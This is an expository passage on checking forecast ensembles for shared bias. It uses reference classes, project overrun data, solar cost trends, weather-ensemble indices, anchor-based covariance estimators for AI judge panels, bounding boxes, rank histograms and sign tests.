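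Together, the tests give good reason to use a reference class early in a project if past estimates have tended to err in the same direction and enough similar cases exist. They don't show that any particular set of uplifts is right. De Reyck and colleagues asked for the 2020 British figures to be tested on projects not used to calculate them, as Bayram and Al-Jibouri had done in Turkey.

### One case, many classes

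The five forecasters' project might be a software project, a small company's project and a project with a new supplier all at once. Each description puts it in a different class, and the classes may have different base rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class, and advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This advice doesn't always lead to a single class. A company may have good records on software projects and on projects with new suppliers, but hardly any on software projects with new suppliers. Each of the two larger classes contains cases that the other leaves out, so neither is narrower.

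Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects not only people who define probability as a frequency but also the other main interpretations, at least if they are to guide our beliefs and decisions. He argued that we should take probabilities given some description as basic, instead of looking for the one true probability of a single event. For example, we can ask how likely a delay is given that this is a software project, or given that it has a new supplier, and each question can have a correct answer.

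Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes a similar point with a medical case. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure presumably based on statistics for women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors could have used different categories and given a different figure.

Checking forecasts against results narrows the choice of reference class but may not settle it. Höltgen counts a set of forecasts as calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. Suppose 35 of 50 software projects and 15 of 50 building projects finish late. Giving every project a 50% chance of being late predicts 50 late projects, and so does giving software projects 70% and building projects 30%. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated over the 100 projects, but only the second is calibrated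 for software projects alone, so it is more useful to someone planning a software project.

The British rail figures show how much the choice can matter. The table applies three classes to the metro line estimated at £300 million.

| Reference class | Projects | Median overrun | 80th percentile | Budget at 50% risk | Budget at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg's rail class, 2004 | 46 | 40% | 57% | £420m | £471m |
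| International rail class, 2020 | 355 | 19% | 60% | £357m | £480m |
| British rail projects only, 2020 | 18 | 12% | 68% | £336m | £504m |

The British class gives the lowest budget at a 50% risk and the highest at a 20% risk, so we can't even call it more or less optimistic than the others. (The 2020 figures apply to estimates without any contingency, whereas some of the 2004 budgets may have included one, so part of the difference may come from how people measured the estimates.)

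One practical safeguard is to fix the reference class before anyone sees the uplift it implies, meaning the percentage added to the cost estimate. In Flyvbjerg's guidance, a guided bus scheme counts as a road project if the buses run on ordinary wheels and as a rail project if they run on tracks. At a 50% risk of overrun, the uplift is 15% for road and 40% for rail. If the promoters of a £100 million scheme could choose the class freely, they could ask for £115 million instead of £140 million. Flyvbjerg warned that such discretion lets optimism back in. Under the 2020 update, analysts use international data whenever the British class has fewer than 20 projects, a rule that anyone can apply in advance.

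Reporting results from several reasonable classes also helps. If the typical project takes 22 to 26 months in all of them, the choice of class hardly matters, and the five forecasters' estimates are below every class's figure. If the typical project takes 14 months in one class and 30 in another, whether the forecasters are too optimistic depends on which class fits the project, and they should discuss that openly.

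A third approach is to weigh similarity against sample size. Small classes give unreliable percentiles, especially in the tails. Even if 20 past projects are perfectly comparable with the new one, the true percentile of a value read off at the 80% mark has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so planners who think they are accepting a 20% risk could easily be accepting 10% or 30%. With 355 projects, the standard error is about 2 points. The 2020 update treats 20 to 30 similar projects as enough for meaningful results, but De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for this.

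We don't have to pick either the small class or the large one, because we can average them. Let σ² be the variance of overruns within a class, and τ² the variance of the true average overruns of different narrow classes around the broad average. With n projects in the narrow class, a standard formula gives its average a weight of

n / (n + σ²/τ²)

and gives the rest of the weight to the broad class. The 18 British rail projects had a mean overrun of 39%, and the international class had 30%. Flyvbjerg's 2006 article gives a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points for rail overruns. If we guess that countries' true averages typically differ from the international one by 10 points, σ²/τ² is about 14.7, the British average gets a weight of 0.55, and the combined estimate is about 35%. If we think countries differ by only 5 points, the weight falls to 0.23 and the estimate to about 32%. The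 guess about τ is a judgement about similarity, but writing it down lets other people see it and disagree.

### Solar costs and trends as reference classes

Sometimes the most useful past cases are earlier years of the same quantity. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, energy and climate that governments use to plan for climate change. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

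After ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year leaves the cost at 77% of its starting value, a fall of 6% leaves it at 54%, and a fall of 15% leaves it at 20%. All 2,905 projections were on the same side of the true value, so no weighted average of them could have come close. Many of the models limited how fast solar power could grow or set a minimum cost for it, and these assumptions pushed their projections in the same direction.

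Extrapolating the historical trend did much better. The price of solar panels had been falling by very roughly 10% a year for decades. At that rate, costs in 2020 would have been 35% of their 2010 level. This was still too high, but closer than any of the models' projections.

A trend is a reference class in which each past year is a case and that year's percentage change is the outcome. It can therefore give a distribution as well as a single forecast. Suppose we have *m* years of data, and the yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost are independent, with a standard deviation of s. If we project the average change *h* years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

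s²(h + h²/m)

The first term comes from yearly fluctuations over the forecast period. The second comes from not knowing the true average rate of change, and it grows with the square of the horizon because an error in the rate adds up every year. With 30 years of data, a ten-year horizon and s = 0.15, the standard deviation is about 0.55, or a factor of 1.7 in cost either way. Around a central forecast of 35%, this gives a range from 20% to 60% of the starting cost, which should contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time. Solar's actual cost was at the lower edge of this range.

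Solar power is a known success, so choosing it as an example with hindsight could make trends look better than they are. Way and colleagues partly answer this objection by using forecasting methods that researchers had tested on past data for more than 50 technologies. Their data also show that coal, oil and gas prices have had no clear long-run downward trend after inflation, so a forecast based on energy sources in general would have shown a much slower fall than one based on solar's own history.

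Armstrong and colleagues list several situations in which forecasters should be cautious about continuing a trend. When the trend goes against the known causes at work, caution reduced errors by 30% on average over ten comparisons. When the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, caution reduced errors by 43%, though in only one comparison. Neither warning applied to solar costs in 2010. The data went back decades, the forecast covered ten years, and manufacturers were learning from growing production, which was a good causal reason for costs to keep falling. The same checks are useful for trends in AI capabilities, which a later section compares with human forecasts, and for deciding whether to trust the class or the ensemble when they disagree.

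## Comparing an ensemble with the reference class before the outcome is known

The simplest way to compare an ensemble with a reference class has four steps:

1. Sort the past outcomes and mark where the ensemble's lowest and highest point forecasts fall among them.
2. Count the share of past cases inside that range.
3. Count the cases below the range and the cases above it separately.
4. Subtract the median of the past cases from the median forecast, and divide the result by the class's interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the past outcomes.

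The division in the last step shows whether the gap is large. A gap of 11 months is small if similar projects take anywhere from one to ten years.

To try this on the five forecasters, here are the lengths in months of 30 past projects, all invented for this example:

11, 14, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 23, 24, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28, 29, 30, 31, 33, 35, 37, 40, 44, 51, 60

The class median is 24 months, and the middle half runs from 20 to 31, so the interquartile range is 11 months. Three of the 30 projects fall within the forecasters' range of 10 to 16 months, and the other 27 took longer. The median forecast of 13 months is 11 months, or one interquartile range, below the class median.

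Thirty cases are enough to show that this gap isn't due to chance. If they are a random sample of such projects, a 95% confidence interval for the true median runs from the 10th-lowest value to the 21st, which is 21 to 29 months. Even the lower end is eight months above the median forecast.

The share inside the range can mislead without the other numbers. The table compares the five forecasters with two other invented panels.

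| Forecasts (months) | Cases inside range | Cases below | Cases above | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 13, 15, 16 | 3 | 0 | 27 | −11 months |
| 23, 24, 24, 24, 25 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| 10, 11, 13, 14, 40 | 27 | 0 | 3 | −11 months |

The second panel's range contains only a sixth of the past cases, but the rest fall almost equally on both sides. We would expect this from people who know the record and have no special information about the project. The third panel's range contains 90% of the cases because one person said 40, while the other four forecasts are as low as before. The share of cases inside the range also tends to rise with panel size. If five forecasts were random draws from the same distribution as the past cases, their range would contain two-thirds of that distribution on average, and with 20 forecasts it would contain about 90%.

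### How weather forecasters do it

Weather forecasters make a similar comparison routinely. ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes an index that condenses it into one number between −1 and +1. Let F(p) be the share of the ensemble's forecasts that lie below the p-th quantile of the reference distribution. The index is

(2/π) ∫ (p − F(p)) / √(p(1 − p)) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

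The Extreme Forecast Index is zero if the ensemble and the reference class have the same distribution, and the square root in its formula gives extra weight to the tails. For the five forecasters and the invented projects, the index is −0.76. In ECMWF's experience, values between 0.5 and 0.8, or between −0.8 and −0.5, usually mean that unusual weather is likely.

We can't conclude that the five forecasters' project is likely to be unusually quick. ECMWF's reading depends on its reference. ECMWF's *Model Climates* explains that the centre runs its current model on past dates and compares each new forecast with those "re-forecasts" instead of with weather observations. If the model always runs two degrees too cold, both the new forecast and the re-forecasts are too cold, so the error largely cancels.

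The equivalent for the five forecasters would be their forecasts at the start of the 30 past projects. A forecast of 13 months is uninformative about this project if they forecast about 13 for every project, but it may well be informative if they usually forecast 24. Comparing their current forecasts with the past durations can't distinguish these cases, because the gap is 11 months in both. If anyone kept the old forecasts, it's worth comparing the current ones with those as well as with the past durations. Asking people to forecast the past projects now won't work, because they know how those projects ended.

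A single index also omits some information that the separate counts show. The *EPS Products Reference Guide* from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, notes that if part of an ensemble is too low for the reference distribution and part is too high, the two partly cancel in the index. Once every forecast is outside the reference range, the index stays at −1 or +1 however far outside the forecasts are.

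### The same check on the pooled distribution

The range of point forecasts leaves out each person's own uncertainty, so we should repeat the check on the pooled distribution. With the earlier bell-shaped distributions, each with a standard deviation of 5 months, the pool's central 80% interval runs from about 6 to 20 months. If the 30 past projects followed the pooled distribution, about 24 would fall inside this interval, three below it and three above. The actual counts are nine inside, none below and 21 above.

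The pool covers more of the class than the point forecasts do, but it is biased in the same direction. As with the stretched forecasts earlier, widening the pool would not move its centre from 13.2 months.

Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, applied this kind of check to the forecast for a planned railway, anonymized as the A-Train. Its sponsors expected 14.1 million passengers in the first year and put the risk of a shortfall of 15% or more at 5%. Of 61 earlier rail forecasts, 80% had shortfalls at least that large. The median line had attracted 51% of its forecast passengers, and the middle half had attracted between 35% and 78%. The A-Train forecast was therefore about 1.1 interquartile ranges above the class median. If the line matched the class average of 59% of forecast, it would have 8.3 million passengers.

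The A-Train had one forecaster instead of five, but the comparison works the same way. In Flyvbjerg's procedure, anyone who finds a gap then checks the forecaster's record, looks for risks specific to the project and invites the forecaster to reply. The consultancy that made the A-Train forecast listed more than 20 similar jobs but gave no figures on how accurate its forecasts had been. Flyvbjerg's data included two of those jobs, and the consultancy had overestimated first-year demand by 175% in one and 500% in the other.

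The consultancy replied that privately funded projects have more accurate forecasts. In Flyvbjerg's data, five private lines had attracted 30% of their expected passengers on average, against 62% for 56 public ones. Five lines is a very small sample, and two of them were the consultancy's own, but the other three averaged only about 32%, so the data don't support the claim. The consultancy also objected that the A-Train was unique. Flyvbjerg answered that a project can be physically unique and still belong to a group whose forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. The investor decided not to invest. Because the line was still a plan, the case shows how to carry out the check but not whether 8.3 million was the better forecast.

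### Why agreement cannot settle the matter

The five forecasters might defend their answer by pointing out that they reached it separately and still agreed. To see how much that is worth, write each person's forecast as

J = t + c + e

where t is the true quantity, c is an error common to all the members, and e is the individual member's own error. (For a forecast, it helps to read t as the best estimate anyone could make from what was knowable at the time. Surprises such as the workshop fire then stay out of c.)

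The five forecasts are close to 13 months. The same five numbers would result if t were 13 and the common error c were 0, or if t were 24 and c were −11. The forecasts differ only because of the individual errors e, so close agreement shows that those errors are similar, but not how large c is.

Collecting more forecasts from the same people doesn't help us separate the variance of the true lengths from the variance of the common error. Suppose they forecast hundreds of projects, and the covariance between any two people's forecasts is 50 squared months. If the true length t, the common error c and the individual error e are independent, this covariance is the variance of t plus the variance of c. It would be 50 if t had a variance of 50 and there was no common error, or if t had a variance of 10 and c had a variance of 40. The forecasts let us estimate only the sum of these two variances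 and the variance of e.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for panels of AI judges that score written answers. If a quantity h varies from answer to answer and averages zero, adding it to t and subtracting it from c changes neither the scores nor any statistic calculated from them. They add that choosing panel members by the covariance of their errors does not by itself deal with unobserved bias. Checks for contradictions between pairs of models, which a later section covers, have a similar limit, because models that give identical answers never contradict each other.

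*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a test in which every language model on a panel gave the same wrong answer to each of six science questions out of 198. The paper counts four of these as genuine errors and traces each one to a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared, such as reporting heat of formation per mole.

The same uncertainty applies when different forecasting methods move together. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AI that can do most economically valuable work. They treat this consistency as a stronger signal, but warn that all the methods share significant limitations. How much stronger the signal is depends on how independent the methods are. The forecasts would also move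 together if experts, traders and modellers all read the same news and overreacted to it.

Separating t from c without outside measurements requires an assumption about them. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that true quality causes the strongest variation that AI judges have in common, and that other shared influences are weaker or affect only some of the judges. Their method reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. It would not help our five forecasters, though. If t and c affect everyone equally, the method finds only one shared pattern and counts all of it as the truth. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful.

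### What an anchor adds

Those human ratings are an example of an *anchor*, a measurement from outside the ensemble. Suppose an anchor is A = t + u, where the error u averages zero and is unrelated to c and e. The covariance between the forecasts and the anchor is then the variance of t alone. If that covariance is 10 and the covariance between forecasters is 50, the common error c must have a variance of 40.

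The averages matter even more for detecting a shared bias. If every forecast is 11 months too low on every project, c never varies, so the covariances show no common error. But the forecasts will average 11 months less than the anchor. The actual lengths of finished projects can serve as the anchor, in which case fires and other surprises make up u.

For yes-or-no judgements, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an anchor made of answers that people have already marked. Suppose an AI judge accepts 90% of the correct answers in this anchor and 30% of the incorrect ones. If half of a new set of answers are correct, the judge will accept 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%. We can work backwards from that 60% to find the share of answers that are correct, which is (60% − 30%) / (90% − 30%), or 50%.

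The marked sample has to suit the new case. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) showed that when researchers use one such sample to compare two AI models, and the judge makes different errors on each, the corrected scores can rank the worse model first with high apparent confidence. Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Small projects could be an equally misleading basis for forecasting large ones.

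Noise in an anchor can also look like shared error. If each person's error is calculated as forecast minus anchor, any mistake in the anchor, u, appears in all five errors. If u has a variance of 9, the common error seems to have a variance of 49 instead of 40. Afrin and Shihab show that a second anchor solves this problem if the two anchors' errors are independent. Their method calculates the errors once with each anchor and takes the covariance between the two sets. This worked in their simulations, but when they used two AI models as anchors on real tasks, the anchors' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means the two anchors tended to rank the open-ended answers in opposite orders, so they can't both be good measures of quality there.

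### Anchors that share the bias

A worse problem arises if the anchor also contains the common error. The anchor is then A = t + λc + u, where λ is the fraction of the common error it contains, and the average difference between the forecasts and the anchor is (1 − λ) times the shared bias. If the shared bias is −11 months and λ = 0.5, the gap is only 5.5 months. If λ = 1, there is no gap and the forecasters look unbiased.

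*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an example of this problem. Language models' ratings of other models' behaviour tended to match those models' descriptions of themselves, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Anyone using the self-descriptions as an anchor would have concluded that the AI judges were accurate.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure this contamination instead of assuming that it is absent. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors. Let K be the covariance between judges, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges' average and each anchor, and P the covariance between the anchors. The variance of t is then

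(KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Neither anchor has to be free of the common error. Suppose t has a variance of 10, the common error has a variance of 40, and the first anchor contains a quarter of that error and the second contains half. Then K = 10 + 40 = 50, M₁ = 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 20, M₂ = 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 and P = 10 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 40 = 15. The formula gives (750 − 600) / (65 − 50) = 10, which is the variance of t. Subtracting 10 from K gives 40, the variance of the common error, and M₁ and M₂ then give the two fractions.

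Using one trusted anchor to test another can give badly wrong results. Sunkavalli simulated a second anchor whose error had a correlation of 0.5 with the judges' common error. When the trusted anchor was clean, the estimate of that correlation was 0.50. As the trusted anchor's own correlation with that error rose to 0.6, the estimate fell to zero, so the badly contaminated second anchor appeared clean.

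Sunkavalli's formula fails if either anchor contains the common error at full strength. Such an anchor is in effect another member of the panel, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. Estimates become unstable shortly before that point. In the simulations, their standard deviation grew about fifteenfold when the correlation between an anchor's error and the common error rose from 0.98 to 0.99.

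The formula also depends on the model being right, so Sunkavalli provides three tests of it:

- Test A needs at least three judges and checks whether every pair has about the same covariance, as the model implies.
- Test B needs at least three anchors and checks whether each pair of anchors gives the same variance for t.
- Test C checks whether judges from the same family, such as models with a common base, vary together more than judges from different families.

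A further check flags estimates that are too close to the point of failure.

Sunkavalli tried Test A on two real panels, and both failed. In the first, three people rated the coherence of 431 stories, and their covariances had an unevenness score of 0.589, against a limit of 0.247. In the second, six language models from different providers graded 499 answers to maths and science questions, and the score was 0.175, against a limit of 0.064. Sunkavalli still applied the formula to the second panel, using three artificial anchors built with known contamination of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The formula gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, so the clean anchor looked heavily contaminated, and the last estimate is impossible for a correlation. The estimator has worked in simulations, but no real panel has yet passed Test A, so it has no valid application to real judges.

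Even if a panel passed the tests, its judges could still share an error with the anchors. If the error affects both equally, the formula counts it as part of t, and none of the tests can detect it. Sunkavalli calls this harmless because it doesn't distort the estimate of contamination, but it is the worst kind of error for someone who wants to know how long a project will take. The method also can't detect a constant bias, because it works with variation around the average. And it needs a lot of data. With 500 cases, Test A detects a moderate departure from the model only 23% of the time, and few organisations have records of 500 similar projects.

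### Is the reference class a clean anchor?

A reference class depends on which past projects people choose to count. People who share the forecasters' assumptions may leave out projects that had the same troubles the forecasters left out of their plan. Suppose they remove the ten slowest of our 30 invented projects because they think each had exceptionally bad luck. The class median falls from 24 to 21.5 months, and the gap falls from 11 months to 8.5. But the interquartile range shrinks from 11 months to 6, so the gap rises from 1.0 to 1.4 interquartile ranges. It is therefore best to report the gap in months as well.

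In Kahneman's example of a team writing a textbook, the reference class came from the memory of Seymour Fox, who had shared the team's optimism. Kahneman admits that this informal survey fell short of scientific standards, but even the fastest team Fox could recall had taken far longer than the highest forecast. If a reference class contains some of the forecasters' bias, the gap between the class and the forecasts looks smaller than it is. When the forecasters' own side chose the cases, a large gap is strong evidence of bias, while a small gap is weak evidence that the forecasters are unbiased. The reverse is true if opponents of the project chose the cases.

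Several checks make a biased choice of class less likely or easier to notice:

- When fixing the class in advance, leave the choice of cases to someone who has no stake in the project and hasn't seen the forecasts.
- List every case left out, with the reason, and repeat the comparison with those cases included.
- Apply each reason to the current project as well. Someone who excludes projects because a supplier went bankrupt should be able to show that this project's suppliers won't.
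- Count the cases that dropped out of the records. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, report survival rates of 97% after one year and only 48% after ten for the American companies in their data.
- Build a second class from different records, with different people choosing the cases. Afrin and Shihab make the same point about anchors, which are most credible as a pair when they work in different ways.
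- Test the class on cases that were not used to build it.

Theising and colleagues show how to do the last of these on a large scale. They object to choosing comparisons by hand because people tend to pick the cases that come to mind most easily. Instead, for each company, they collected earlier companies that resembled it in one respect, such as profit margin, and used those companies' later sales growth as the forecast distribution. They then checked where the company's actual growth fell in that distribution. If the classes are good, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. Using data on 21,808 companies from 1950 to 2019, they found that past operating margins were especially good for choosing the classes.

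An organisation with only a few projects can use a simpler version. About half of the projects that finish after the class is fixed should take longer than its median of 24 months. If eight or more of the next ten do, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, the class itself is probably too optimistic. The test has to use new projects because half of those already in the class are above its median by definition.

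## Testing for shared bias on forecasts that have resolved

Before forecasts resolve, a gap between an ensemble and its reference class is only a reason to suspect a shared bias. Once a number of them have resolved, we can measure their errors. The simplest measure is how often the truth fell between the lowest and highest forecasts. Judd, Smith and Weisheimer (2007), in *How good is an ensemble at capturing truth?*, call this range the ensemble's *bounding box*. When an ensemble forecasts several quantities, such as the temperature in many places, the box captures the truth only if each true value lies within the range of its forecasts.

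Their calculation treats the members as independent random draws from some distribution. Let p be the share of that distribution below the truth. An ensemble of n members misses only if all of them fall below the truth, which has probability pⁿ, or all of them fall above it, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of capture is therefore

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Judd and colleagues call an ensemble unbiased if the truth lies at the median of the distribution, so that p is one half. Five members then capture the truth 94% of the time, and six capture it 97% of the time. Bias lowers these figures quickly. If the distribution is bell-shaped, five members capture the truth 58% of the time when it is one standard deviation from the centre, and 11% of the time when it is two.

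Adding members of the same kind can make up for a bias, but it takes a great many of them. In *A new view of seasonal forecast skill* (2005), Weisheimer, Smith and Judd calculate that when the truth is 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, a 95% capture rate takes almost 100 times as many members as when there is no bias. Our five forecasters have a much larger bias. Their individual errors in the earlier table had a variance of 6, or a standard deviation of about 2.4 months, so their bias of 11 months is about 4.5 standard deviations. It would take more than 800,000 similar forecasters to have a 95% chance that at least one forecast was high enough.

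### How often a good ensemble misses

To use the test, we need to know how often an unbiased ensemble would miss. The 94% figure is too strict because it assumes the truth is always at the centre of the members' distribution. A more realistic standard is that the truth is *exchangeable* with the members, meaning it behaves like one more forecast from the same source.

The n forecasts and the truth then make n + 1 values, each equally likely to be the lowest and equally likely to be the highest. The truth falls below all the forecasts with probability 1/(n + 1) and above them all with the same probability, so it falls outside their range with probability 2/(n + 1). (Averaging the capture formula over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the same answer.) The range of five experts' forecasts should therefore miss the truth a third of the time by chance, and a project should take longer than all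 five expected one time in six, so one miss is weak evidence of shared bias.

Repeated misses on the same side are much stronger evidence. If three independent projects all take longer than the highest of five forecasts, the probability under exchangeability is (1/6)³, or about 0.5%. That figure applies only if we named the side in advance. If we would also have counted three projects that all took less time than the lowest forecast, the probability doubles to 0.9%. The figure also assumes that we checked only those three projects. Someone who looks through ten projects has a 22% chance of finding at least three that took longer than every forecast.

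The benchmark of one third can be too low when the members are people giving their best guesses. Surprises such as the workshop fire move the outcome but not the forecasts, so even unbiased guesses can be closer to one another than to the truth. In the earlier model of shared luck and individual errors, the truth is exchangeable with the forecasts if forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is instead 0.8, roughly what Diebold and colleagues estimated for economists' short-range growth forecasts, the range of five unbiased forecasts with bell-shaped errors would miss the outcome 58% of the time. The probability of three misses in a row on a named side would rise from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

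A high miss rate alone doesn't establish a shared bias, because an unbiased ensemble with too little spread will also miss often. With an unbiased ensemble, though, outcomes will fall above the range about as often as below it.

### Seasonal forecasts and the width of the box

Weisheimer and colleagues tried the bounding-box test on DEMETER, a European project that combined seven models of the ocean and atmosphere. Each model ran from nine slightly different starting conditions, which gave 63 forecasts. The researchers looked at near-surface air temperature every six hours, up to six months ahead, at 10,224 points around the globe between 1989 and 1998. They took the truth from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a model.

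If the truth were exchangeable with the 63 forecasts, it would fall outside their range 2/64 of the time, or about 3%. Weisheimer and colleagues counted the points where the ensemble's range missed the truth less than 5% of the time. The original forecasts met this standard at about half of the points. They did well over the continents, but in some ocean regions their range missed the truth 30% of the time or more.

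A range can capture the outcome simply by being wide. A forecast of one month to 20 years will capture the length of almost every project, but it isn't very informative. The researchers therefore compared the width of each range with the local climate record, which is the gap between the lowest and highest temperatures on record for that month. The table shows the results after they corrected each model for its own average error.

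| Capture rate and width of range | Land points | Sea points |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95%, no wider than the climate record | 36.5% | 1.1% |
| Above 95%, wider than the record | 24.9% | 25.7% |
| Below 95%, no wider than the record | 22.1% | 42.7% |
| Below 95%, wider than the record | 16.4% | 30.4% |

The ensemble was clearly useful over a good part of the land, where it captured the truth with a range narrower than the record. It was hardly ever both reliable and narrow over the sea. The paper's abstract makes the results look better, reporting capture above 95% at "over a third of the grid points" and a range narrower than the local climate. About 38% of all points met the capture condition, but the table implies that only about one in eight met both conditions.

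Ranges less than 0.6 times as wide as the climate record almost never contained the true value. By the same measure, our five forecasters' range of six months is only about an eighth as wide as the record of 30 past projects, which runs from 11 to 60 months. Five forecasts will naturally span less than 63, but a range this narrow is still a warning sign.

After the bias correction, the share of all points with capture above 95% fell from about 50% to 38%, although one would expect the correction to raise the capture rate. The rate did rise in the cold waters off the western coasts of Africa and the Americas, but around the Caribbean and Indonesia the ensemble missed much more often than before.

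A likely reason is that the models had different biases, which had kept their forecasts far apart. The range was wider than the climate record at 83% of sea points before the correction and at 56% afterwards. Some of the original success probably came from some models running too warm and others too cold, with the truth in between. The capture rate depends on both bias and width, so a correction can reduce the bias and still lower the rate. Measuring bias specifically requires recording where the truth fell relative to the forecasts.

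### Reading a rank histogram

A *rank histogram* does this. For each resolved question, we count the forecasts that were below the truth, then plot how often each count occurred. With five forecasters, the count runs from 0, when the truth was lower than every forecast, to 5, when it was higher than every forecast. Judd and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, with rank histograms giving more detail about the ensemble's distribution.

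If the truth is exchangeable with the forecasts, all six counts are equally likely and the histogram is roughly flat. The table gives invented results for four panels, each with five people and 60 finished projects, so a flat histogram would have about ten projects in each column.

| Panel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, suitable spread | 9 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
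| Shared bias towards short forecasts | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| No bias, too little spread | 20 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Opposite biases on small and large projects | 19 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 19 |

A slope indicates a shared bias. Here it rises to the right because projects usually took longer than most of the panel expected. If the forecasts had usually been too long, it would rise to the left. A U shape normally means too little spread, since the truth often falls outside the range, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Too much spread produces a hump in the middle, as does a panel in which some members always lean low and others always high.

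The last two panels have almost the same histogram but need different corrections. The final panel overestimates its 30 small projects and underestimates its 30 large ones. When the two groups are counted separately, the counts from 0 to 5 are 19, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the small projects, and 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 19 for the large ones. The two histograms slope steeply in opposite directions, so their sum is U-shaped.

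Someone who saw only the combined histogram would probably widen the forecasts. The range would then capture more projects, but the forecasts would still be too long for small projects and too short for large ones. It is better to shorten the forecasts for small projects and lengthen those for large ones. To avoid this mistake, we should plot separate histograms for different kinds of question. We should choose the groups beforehand, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 60 projects will find a slope in one of the histograms.

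Small groups also make the histogram hard to read. Even with 60 projects, chance will typically move each column about three away from ten. The average count is a more sensitive check for a slope. For a panel of five, it should be 2.5, with a standard error of 0.22 if there are 60 independent projects. The panel with the shared bias averages 3.6, about five standard errors too high. The panel with opposite biases averages exactly 2.5, so this check misses its problem.

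### The sign test and the mean signed error

With only a handful of resolved questions, a histogram is of little use, but we can still use the *sign test*, which counts how often the ensemble's median forecast was too low. If the forecasts have no tendency either way, each outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median. Unlike the benchmark of one third, this test doesn't depend on how far apart the members' forecasts are.

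Suppose the median forecasts of a panel for ten unrelated projects had these signed errors, in months:

−14, −12, −11, −9, −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, +2

Nine of the ten misses are negative. If misses were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of at least nine falling on the same side would be 22/1,024, or about 2.1%. The test has little power with small samples. Even five out of five on the same side has a probability of 6.25%, so the test needs at least six questions to get below the usual 5% threshold.

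The sign test ignores the size of the errors. The *mean signed error*, which estimates the size of the bias, is −7.0 months here. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the ten errors, 4.8 months, divided by the square root of ten, or about 1.5 months. A 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from −10.4 to −3.6 months. So we can be fairly sure that the panel's forecasts tend to be too low, but the right correction could be anywhere from about four months to ten.

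One extreme error can distort this estimate. Suppose the worst project ran 90 months over the panel's forecast instead of 14. The mean signed error doubles to −14.6 months, but the confidence interval now runs from −34 to +5. Because it includes zero, the evidence for a bias looks weaker, even though the larger error is in the same direction as most of the others. The sign test result doesn't change, because nine of the ten errors still have the same sign.

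Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors appear to have very fat tails, with extreme errors far more common than under a bell curve. Cooke's simulations show that averages of such data may never settle down, however many cases we add, so it is sensible to report the median signed error alongside the mean. Ratios of forecast to outcome also help when projects differ greatly in size.

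The two tests can also disagree when there is no shared bias. The sign test assumes that forecasters are trying to predict the median. Rail costs have a long upper tail, so someone who correctly forecast the mean cost would be too high on more than half of the projects. The sign test would then suggest a bias, although the mean signed error would be close to zero.

For yes-or-no questions, we compare the panel's probabilities with how often the events happened. Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance to each of 40 independent events. We would expect 12 of them to happen, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 2.9. If 20 happen, the panel's probabilities were probably too low. We can interpret the direction of the error only if "yes" is consistently the good outcome or consistently the bad one. Optimism would raise the probability of "yes" for "Will the project finish on time?" but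 lower it for "Will the project be late?", so the errors would have opposite signs.

These calculations are worth repeating for each member. If the five members' mean signed errors are −10, −8, −7, −6 and −4 months, they share a bias and new weights can't remove it. If one of those errors were +5 instead, the mean errors would fall on both sides of zero, so some choice of weights would remove the bias.

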